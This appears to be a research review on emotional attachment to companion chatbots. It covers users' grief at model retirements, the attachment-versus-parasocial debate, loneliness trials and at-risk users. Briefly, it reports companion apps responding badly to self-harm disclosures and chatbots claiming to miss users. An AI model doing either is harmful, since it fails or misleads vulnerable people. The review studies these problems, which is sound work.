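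Users seem to want to keep a personality rather than a piece of software. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Banks collected written responses from 58 users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experienced the closure as a complex emotional loss and often described it as a death, metaphorical or literal. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) likewise tried to transfer their companions from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5."

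### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on "how much of an attachment some people have to specific AI models". The company retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) describes angry and grieving users, many of whom belonged to a 48,000-user Reddit community for people with AI partners. They found the newer models lacking in emotion and understanding.

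Eight months later, some were still campaigning under the name Keep4o. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, one long-standing supporter proposed in October that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Others could then run GPT-4o without OpenAI having to maintain it. The supporter did not ask for the training data or methods. OpenAI was also about to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from its service for software developers, though later versions remained available there.

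The campaigners' refusal to accept more capable models is some evidence that they want a particular companion. But people can also campaign for a product they simply prefer, as Coca-Cola drinkers did when the company changed its recipe in 1985, a comparison De Freitas and colleagues make themselves. An analysis of Keep4o that Do and colleagues summarise found both motives among users, who had come to depend on GPT-4o for practical tasks and also saw it as an irreplaceable companion.

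Similar complaints have followed at least one later change. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the loss of that model "painful" and its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Either people form bonds with successive models fairly quickly, or some of the anger at each retirement comes from losing a familiar tool.

### Grief, withdrawal or a bad service

Do and colleagues studied 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They used software to measure emotional language in Reddit posts, and a statistical model to account for existing trends and for shifts on comparison forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the platform changes. Several of these rose more when a change removed features that users had used to keep up the relationship.

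However, their sample is skewed towards upsetting events. They included a change only if it made a companion completely inaccessible or if users were recorded reacting badly to it. The results therefore describe what happens after an unpopular change, and don't show how often changes cause distress. An overall rise in distressed language could also come from distressed people posting more often, without anyone becoming more distressed.

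Some researchers interpret the same reactions as signs of addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the anger, grief and distress of Replika users to withdrawal. A person in withdrawal should feel better with any source of a similar experience, as a smoker does with another brand of cigarette, whereas a grieving person wants one individual back. The Keep4o campaign and the attempts to transfer companions fit grief better. But people who switched to another chatbot and felt fine probably didn't join a campaign, so these examples can't show which reaction is more common.

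*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* offers a milder explanation for the distress users feel when a mental health service that uses AI is discontinued. The distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing support, and partly a matter of consumer protection. Someone whose therapist's practice closed overnight would have good reason to be upset even without a deep attachment to the therapist.

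Nobody has properly tested whether distress ends when the companion returns. Replika offered to restore erotic roleplay to earlier users on 24 March 2023, but the published study's 30-day window had closed by then. Posts from the following weeks might show whether users felt relieved or had become wary. Some might have felt both, like Ainsworth's anxious-resistant infants when a parent returned.

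### Comfort and confidence

To show that a chatbot serves as a safe haven, researchers would need to find that distressed people choose it over other available comforts, and that it calms them more than an unfamiliar chatbot giving equally kind replies. The comparison with an unfamiliar chatbot is needed because kind words from anyone can help.

Many users report comfort. In a survey of students who used Replika, which Impram and Szabo's team included in their review, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt the app gave them moderate to high social support. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* quotes one student: "Replika is always there for me". The students were looking back on their own experience, and people the app had disappointed had probably stopped using it.

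Experiments give better evidence that chatbots comfort people, but not that people form a bond with them. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. A stranger is by definition not an attachment figure, so if one helps about as much, the relief must come largely from the conversation itself.

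The evidence that chatbots act as a secure base is weaker still. In a six-week study that De Freitas cites, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without the app. In the Common Sense Media survey, 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions. But practising with a chatbot could build confidence without any attachment, as rehearsing a speech in front of a mirror can. In the university study, the comparison group had no app, so a diary or a weekly club might have worked as well. A better experiment would give people a difficult task, such as a job interview, and randomly assign some to talk beforehand to their own companion and others to an unfamiliar chatbot with the same abilities. If the companion is a secure base, those who talked to their own should approach the task more boldly.

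### The strict review

Impram and Szabo's team wanted to know "what researchers had actually measured" when they used words such as attachment, dependence and addiction. They reviewed research published or posted between 2010 and 2025. They separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from those that generate their own replies. The review included 12 original studies, of which ten were peer-reviewed and two were preprints.

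The reviewers found that people form personally meaningful connections with chatbots, but that the studies do not show attachment in the strict sense, with all four markers, or a distinct behavioural addiction. They say involvement varies widely, and they reject the idea that everyone who grows fond of a chatbot is heading towards a disorder.

In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, an earlier review of 30 studies, Mitchell and Jeon argued that research on emotional bonds with robots rarely draws on established attachment theory. If researchers never ask about the four markers, their studies can't show whether the markers are present.

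The review by Impram and Szabo's team has its own weaknesses. The original records of its database search were lost, so the team checked each source against published records, dropped two, and added one they had overlooked. They don't claim that the final set is complete. The review's coverage also ends before the loss study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. That study strengthens the evidence for separation distress but adds much less on the other markers, so the review's main conclusion still holds.

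### How long attachment takes

Another reason for caution is that attachment takes time to form. In the 1990s Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman asked adults whom they liked to be near, turned to when upset, missed most and counted on. Hazan and Zeifman estimated that a romantic partner becomes a full attachment figure after about two years on average. People seek closeness to a new partner early on, but come to rely on them as a secure base much later.

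By that standard, a four-week trial could detect only the beginning of a bond. In the trial of warm and cold models, each participant talked to their model for at most about three and a half hours in total. A negative result would therefore not have shown that people can't form full attachments to chatbots.

The two-year estimate may not apply to chatbots, though. Attachment could form faster, since some Replika users talk for hours every day and chatbots are available at three in the morning, when a new partner may be asleep. It could also form more slowly, since a couple go through illnesses, quarrels and moves together, which test whether they can rely on each other. Researchers could find out by asking companion-app users Hazan and Zeifman's questions every few months and seeing whether the chatbot's name begins to replace a person's in the answers.

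### What attachment scales measure

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, a questionnaire developed in Japan, adapts the two dimensions of adult attachment, anxiety and avoidance, to AI. Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* explains that people high in anxiety seek emotional reassurance from AI, while people high in avoidance prefer to keep their distance.

These dimensions describe how a person behaves in a relationship, not whether an attachment bond exists. This rarely causes trouble in studies of human relationships, because researchers usually ask about a parent or partner to whom the person is presumably attached. With a chatbot, the scores are ambiguous. Low anxiety and low avoidance would count as security with a spouse, but someone who enjoys chatting with an AI and would not miss it could give the same answers. High avoidance might mean discomfort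 with closeness, or only that the person sees no reason to confide in a computer program.

A survey published in *Technology in Society* in 2026 covers far more people than the companion-app studies do. According to Silicon Canals, 7,027 people took part, from China, Germany, South Africa and the United States. *Tool or Companion?* cites recent research in several countries in which emotional attachment to chatbots was associated with feeling supported, less lonely and not judged, and with a sense of privacy. These associations help explain why people like chatbots. But people also value privacy and freedom from judgement in a diary, and a survey at a single point in time can't show that a bond lasts or that someone would be distressed to lose it.

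Scales of dependence have a similar problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a paper that defines addiction to generative AI as "excessive attachment" combined with difficulty stopping. A study that adopts this definition can't test whether attachment leads to addiction, because the definition already makes attachment part of addiction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* cautions that a high dependence score does not by itself indicate addiction or harm, and Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Impram and Szabo's team reserve the term problematic use for people who lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm, so missing a chatbot does not qualify on its own.

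### Attachment or parasocial relationship

The main rival description is the parasocial relationship. Distress alone can't show which description is right, because people also feel it when parasocial relationships end. In 2004 the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen asked Israeli adults how they would feel if their favourite television character went off the air. Those with stronger parasocial relationships expected to be more upset, and so did those with an anxious attachment style. Keren Eyal and Cohen surveyed 279 students after the last episode of the sitcom *Friends* and found that the strength of the relationship with a favourite character best predicted their distress. De Freitas cites similar research on Reddit users who mourned the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

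People can grieve for someone who never knew of them. Users reacted to GPT-4o's retirement much as fans react to a cancelled series, with a slogan and a campaign to bring the model back. Unlike a television character, though, a chatbot can reply to someone who has just had bad news, so the clearest difference between the two should appear when people seek comfort. Comfort-seeking is also the aspect of established bonds for which researchers have the least evidence.

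Researchers have tried to settle whether the bond is attachment by defining it, but their definitions differ. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way and non-reciprocal, which makes it sound parasocial. *What is Digital Attachment?* distinguishes it from parasocial ties and includes "reciprocal responsiveness" among its defining features. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of reactions to losing AI companions, draws on both attachment and parasocial theory. It finds that distress is associated with disruptions and users' existing vulnerabilities, but does not establish causes.

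"Parasocial" describes the structure of a relationship, while "attachment" describes what the relationship does for the person, such as providing comfort. Chatbots fit the first term insofar as they have no stake in the relationship. A one-sided relationship can still be comforting, so both terms may apply to the same user. The evidence supports using "attachment" for some committed users of companion apps, mainly because of how they react to losing the chatbot, but not for the typical ChatGPT user.

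Some design decisions depend on which description is right. If users only prefer a familiar product, a company that retires a model can offer a better one or a refund. If they are attached, a more capable replacement may still feel like a loss, and the company has to consider how the relationship ends. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed for such endings. If the main problem is that users mistake a one-sided relationship for a mutual one, the priority is to stop chatbots from claiming to miss their users.

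Attachment theory also makes consistency a safety concern. Children whose caregivers respond unpredictably tend to become anxious and cling harder, and De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates could have a similar effect on users. Audits have found that companion apps often respond badly when someone mentions self-harm, which could also have this effect if the app is usually warm.

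## What chatbot companionship does to loneliness and human relationships

A bond with a chatbot can help or harm someone whether or not it counts as attachment. Companion apps might relieve loneliness, or they might take up time and affection that people would otherwise give each other. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want, so someone can be lonely in company or be alone without feeling lonely. Loneliness can be a passing feeling or a condition that lasts for months, and chatbots seem to affect the passing feeling much more than the lasting condition.

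### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). Before and after the activity, participants rated statements such as "I feel left out", and these ratings were used to calculate a loneliness score out of 100.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
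|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger doing the same paid task. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube only just missed statistical significance in a group of 37, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from videos. Only 37% of the people who talked to a chatbot posing as a human believed it was human. The researchers excluded the rest, so that group was no longer a random sample.

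People also underestimated the chatbot. Before the conversation, they expected to feel lonelier and less connected afterwards than they turned out to feel.

A later experiment with 1,381 people tested what makes such a conversation reduce loneliness. It compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions: a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, and a limited chatbot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited chatbot. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot.

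In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the chatbot's competence did. As in the experiment with the desk robot Travis, the researchers randomised how the machine behaved but not whether people felt heard, so other differences between the chatbots could have contributed. The formal assistant was colder than most of today's general assistants, so its result probably understates how much comfort people get from ChatGPT or Claude.

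Asking about loneliness both before and after a chat might encourage people to report an improvement, so De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people only afterwards. People who had talked to the companion averaged 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. Annoyance with the limited chatbot can't explain much of this gap, because that chatbot had hardly changed people's loneliness in the earlier experiment.

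### Relief that does not build up

To see whether the relief lasts, the same researchers had people spend 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A comparison group only rated their loneliness once a day. The chatbot group had 314 people who completed all seven days, and the comparison group had 362.

Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant over the other six. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but so did loneliness in the comparison group, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that gradual decline.

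Most of the relief had worn off by the next session. Before their chats, people in the chatbot group had an average loneliness score of 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day and 35.0 on the third. In the later paper on attachment, De Freitas describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, among the 155 people who completed the study, the groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and social lives. The groups also did not differ in how they thought the activity had affected their dealings with family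 and friends. However, a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group will usually detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

After one week and again after two, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, at about 1.95 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a stronger desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and didn't specify that it should come from a person, so some participants may have wanted to talk to Replika.

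The researchers contacted everyone again four weeks later. Of those who replied, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app after the study, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Replika is evidently not habit-forming for most people who try it at a researcher's request, though people who download it on their own may respond differently.

The month-long trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI was much larger. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Neither choice had a reliable effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. (In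 the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues had reported some effects of voice and topic, which still appear in press coverage.)

People who chose to spend longer on ChatGPT tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to be more dependent on it. These associations were small. Although they come from a randomised trial, they are only correlations, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. People who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT for longer.

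Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results can't show whether using it makes people more or less lonely. Across all the groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less, but either change could have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports on a Canadian trial that compared a chatbot with the kind of human contact it might replace. The participants were 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student either texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, texted daily with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers, including the psychologists Dunigan Folk and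 Elizabeth Dunn, had instructed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and show care.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who kept the journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports, however, that students were in a less negative mood immediately after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

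Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), offers a related explanation: talking to a chatbot doesn't provide "that sense of being known by another person". People can feel heard during a conversation, as De Freitas and colleagues' participants did with Jessie, and still feel that nobody knows them.

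Another, more practical explanation is that a fellow student can save someone a seat at a lecture or bring them along to a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. These students could become friends, whereas the strangers in the 15-minute experiment would probably never meet again. This may be why a person did better than a chatbot here but not in the 15-minute experiment.

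The comparison was not entirely fair to the chatbot. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have helped them trust each other. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, though memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long trial of warm and cold models. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and they had hundreds of potential friends nearby. A housebound 80-year-old might benefit more from a chatbot, a possibility Dunn also raises.

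The six-week trial of a wellness companion did find that students who used the app became less lonely than those without it, and that their wellbeing improved, according to De Freitas, one of its authors. But the comparison group was given no other activity, and in the Canadian trial even participants who kept a journal became slightly less lonely. An app designed to improve students' wellbeing may also work differently from one designed to keep them company.

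### Why chatbot users may be lonelier

Outside trials, people choose whether to use a chatbot for company, and lonely people seem more likely to do so. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of loneliness in 19.5% of app reviews for Replika but only 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Chatbot users could therefore be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

A survey could make a helpful chatbot look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of them use a chatbot for company, and so do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. If the chatbot then cures the loneliness of 20 users, the rate among users falls to 44%, which is still far higher than the rate among non-users.

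Random assignment solves this problem, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Other designs solve only part of it.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that, overall, those who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing, but those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The second finding held whether the researchers identified companionship use from users' stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or chat histories that 237 of them donated. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, could not rule out self-selection.

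Intense use was associated with higher wellbeing among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, but not among those who gave companionship as their main purpose. In the companionship group, people who disclosed more to chatbots also tended to report lower wellbeing. Neither pattern appeared reliably when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of the relationship. Disclosure between people usually brings closeness and is associated with higher wellbeing. But in the chat histories, 61% of the conversations with high disclosure involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more to confide, so the crisis could explain both the disclosure and the low wellbeing.

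The survey also tested whether chatbots make up for a lack of friends. People with fewer close relationships were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and confided in them more. If chatbots filled the gap, having few friends should have mattered less to the wellbeing of people who used them this way, but the researchers found no sign that it did. This weakens the case that chatbots can substitute for friends, but it doesn't show that they make anyone lonelier. The title of Stanford HAI's own announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes beyond what a single survey can establish.

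### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly to see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

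When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. Both effects were small and about the same size. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the link from isolation to later chatbot use intuitive and the link from chatbot use to later isolation more surprising.

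The second effect is less certain than the first. It appeared when the researchers measured isolation with a single question, but not when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On that measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. Either the single question detected something real that the broader measure missed, or the result was a fluke. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

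The change that came first didn't necessarily cause the other. Losing a job, for example, might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in March and to feel cut off from former colleagues by July. The surveys included questions about some such events, including breakups and moves, and none was followed by more chatbot use. But the surveys couldn't cover everything, and Folk told 404 Media that other life changes might explain both trends.

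*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare how writing changed over time among people who took up companion chatbots and similar people who didn't. The results were mixed. Companion users came to express more emotion and grief, but also wrote more about relationships with others. Matching can only account for differences that show up in the data, and many people never post about the event that led them to download the app.

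### Users who say that Replika kept them alive

The most striking claim of benefit comes from the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (3%) said the app had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. De Freitas notes that they volunteered this in answers to open-ended questions about how the app had affected them. That makes the answers more credible, but it also means that others with the same experience may not have mentioned it.

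Such reports show what users believe happened, and they deserve to be taken seriously because users know things about that night that no researcher does. But suicidal feelings often pass, and these students can't know what they would have done without the app. Some might have phoned a friend or a helpline. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died or given up on the app. It therefore can't show that the app prevents more suicides than it contributes to, or give a rate for users in general.

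The students were also unusually lonely, with 90% reporting loneliness compared with 53% in similar groups. That fits the idea that lonely people seek out companion apps. It also means the app was reaching people who needed help, some of whom may have had nobody else to talk to at that moment.

### How these findings fit together

The short experiments and the longer trials are compatible because they measure different things. A chat can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without giving them more people to see. If the relief wears off by the next day, as it seemed to in the week-long experiment, there is little reason to expect a large improvement after a month. This fits the trial of warm and cold models, which found that warmth brought no gain in wellbeing over four weeks.

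The poor outcomes among some heavy users could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier, that lonely people use chatbots heavily, or both. The trials can't show which explanation is right, because they assigned people only five to fifteen minutes a day, far less than the heaviest users spend.

Researchers could test the effect of heavy use by asking a randomly chosen group of heavy users to cut down for a month and comparing them with others who carried on as usual. If heavy use causes loneliness, those who cut down should become less lonely. The experiment would need safeguards because some participants might find the separation distressing or lose their main source of comfort.

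The evidence so far indicates that companion chatbots reliably provide brief relief but probably have little effect on the loneliness of the average person who uses one for a few minutes a day. It is plausible that they make some people lonelier, but the evidence for this is correlational, and the strongest correlation disappeared under a broader measure.

### Replacing people

Time with a chatbot displaces human contact only if the person would otherwise have spent that time with people. Someone who talks to Replika instead of watching YouTube alone may be slightly better off, but if they would otherwise have texted a classmate, they may be missing out on a friendship. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than what it replaces.

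Researchers don't know how often people make each of these swaps. The heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial socialised less, but people who socialise less also have more time for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues found that people with more close relationships tended to have higher wellbeing, but this link was weaker among people who used chatbots intensely. Chatbot use may have drawn people away from their friends, or people who got less from their friendships may have turned to chatbots.

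Some results point the other way. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had emotional conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini while 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. This doesn't show that they sought out more company, though, and five weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse.

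Chatbots could also displace human relationships without taking time away from them, by changing what people expect from each other. In the Common Sense Media survey, 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. A friend who is sometimes tired or distracted might seem worse than a chatbot that always replies kindly. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether people lower their opinion of their friends as a result.

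### Practising for people

A chatbot might also help people talk to each other, by letting a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation first, when mistakes don't matter. 18% of teenagers had used companions to practise social interactions.

Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest caution in relying on users' own judgments of whether a companion chatbot helps them. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but they did not score reliably higher on a separate questionnaire about their social health. They may have noticed an improvement too small or specific for the questionnaire to detect, or their fondness for the chatbot may have influenced their answers.

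A chatbot is also an undemanding practice partner because it doesn't get bored, take offence or need cheering up. The students in the Canadian trial offered Sam much less sympathy than they offered each other. Someone who practises mainly on chatbots may get better at talking about their own problems but learn little about responding to other people's.

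## Which users are at risk and whether a system can identify them

Chatbot companionship may have little effect on the average user and still harm a minority. To protect that minority, a company must first define "at-risk user." The term can mean someone likely to form a strong bond with a chatbot, someone likely to suffer because of the bond, or someone likely to suffer if the bond ends.

### Bonding, harm and loss

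Many people rely on a chatbot emotionally without visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified. They also looked for harms linked to the chatbot, such as distress or lost confidence. They found at least one of the behaviours in 72 histories but a harm in only 12. At least 60 histories showed signs of reliance and no harm, although some users may have been harmed in ways they never mentioned to the chatbot.

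People can also be harmed without having a strong bond with a chatbot. One man in the study had just learned that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and he asked Replika for advice. It asked for his name, and he replied that he felt ignored and was heartbroken. A search for the most attached users would probably have missed him.

The people who would suffer most from losing a chatbot may be those it has helped. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, quotes one who said that a chatbot "got me through a really dark time". Other users described intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible. A chatbot may help someone through a bad year, but that person may still struggle if it disappears while they rely on it.

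One person can face all of these risks. A woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her companion that it had helped keep her alive. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

Most research on individual differences examines who bonds with chatbots, because a single questionnaire can measure how close people feel to one. Harm is harder to study because it may take months to appear, and researchers usually have to wait for a company to withdraw a chatbot before they can study how users respond to losing it.

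### Attachment anxiety and avoidance

People high in attachment anxiety want frequent reassurance, which a chatbot can give at any hour and as often as they ask. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, tested whether this affects how people use a general assistant. They surveyed 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 about their romantic relationships and their experiences with ChatGPT.

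The table shows how each dimension of attachment style was related to these experiences, after allowing for age, gender and frequency of use. A positive number means that more anxious or avoidant people scored higher.

| Experience with ChatGPT | Anxiety | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 0.43 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Trust in its information | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Changes in how they write, learn or communicate | 0.19 | 0.03 (not significant) |
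| Feeling more capable | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Worry about relying on it too much | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

Emotional engagement covered feeling understood by ChatGPT, feeling relief after discussing personal matters, and finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people. About 39% of participants agreed with the last of these. Anxious users did not send more messages than others, so a company could not find them by looking for heavy use.

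Wang and colleagues describe anxious users as a vulnerable group because they trust ChatGPT more and change their behaviour more in response to it. That could hurt them if ChatGPT's advice is bad, but the study did not measure harm, and anxious users also felt more capable. The result on worry is also hard to interpret because it rests on one question about relying on ChatGPT "for tasks", and someone who depends on it heavily for comfort could truthfully answer no.

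The evidence on avoidance is conflicting. Wang and colleagues found no link between avoidance and emotional engagement, but Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, found that some avoidant students did turn to ChatGPT with their feelings. They interviewed seven undergraduates in romantic relationships. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture, so the study provides no evidence about anxious students. The secure students used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts alongside talking to other people. The avoidant students used it to avoid opening up to a partner, and one called it a possible "crutch".

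Both findings could be right. Some avoidant people may confide in nobody, including chatbots, while others may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, and the two groups could cancel out in a survey average. Seven interviews can't show how common either response is, but they suggest a harm that measures of bonding would miss. A student who feels little for ChatGPT could still use it to avoid a conversation they need to have with someone close to them.

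### Loneliness and seeing machines as human-like

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation of why some people see human qualities in things more readily than others do. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) summarise its three factors in *The User-In-Context Framework*. First, people know more about human beings than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit, as it does with a machine that writes in sentences. Second, they want to understand and predict what things will do, and may explain a printer's behaviour by deciding it is in a bad mood. Third, they see human qualities in things more readily when they lack connection with other people.

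Loneliness should matter because it gives people a motive to see an ambiguous object as someone. A lonely person wants company, which a gadget can't provide but something with intentions and feelings might. Loneliness could have this effect without making people worse at telling machines from humans.

Experiments support this account. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated the test with 178 people in 2016 and found the same link. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them humanize the gadgets less, which suggests that the need for connection is a cause. Attachment anxiety predicted this tendency more strongly than loneliness did, so the two may partly measure the same wish for closeness.

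Fabes and colleagues report that lonelier people tend to see chatbots as more human-like, trust them more and feel more emotionally connected to them. People who readily see human qualities in things feel more socially connected after talking to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close relationships are more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, November 2026) complicates this. The study re-analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT. It used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, and found five groups. The table shows each group's average scores on seven-point scales, from the most bonded group to the least.

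| Group | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Belief that it can feel | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 4.05 |

The most bonded users were the least lonely, which is the opposite of what the loneliness account predicts. They also valued the AI most for its usefulness, so practical use does not rule out a strong bond. On average, they did not agree that the AI could feel, though they came closer to agreeing than other users did.

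Several explanations could reconcile this with the earlier findings. Loneliness may lead people to try AI companionship without determining how close they become, and everyone in this survey was already using AI socially. A satisfying bond may have made some of them less lonely, although the trials of chatbots found little lasting relief. The measure of companionship was based on questions about enriching and mutually beneficial exchanges, so a user with an intense but unhappy bond would have scored lower and might have been placed in another group. The most bonded group contained only about 30 people, and group membership explained 4% of the variation in loneliness.

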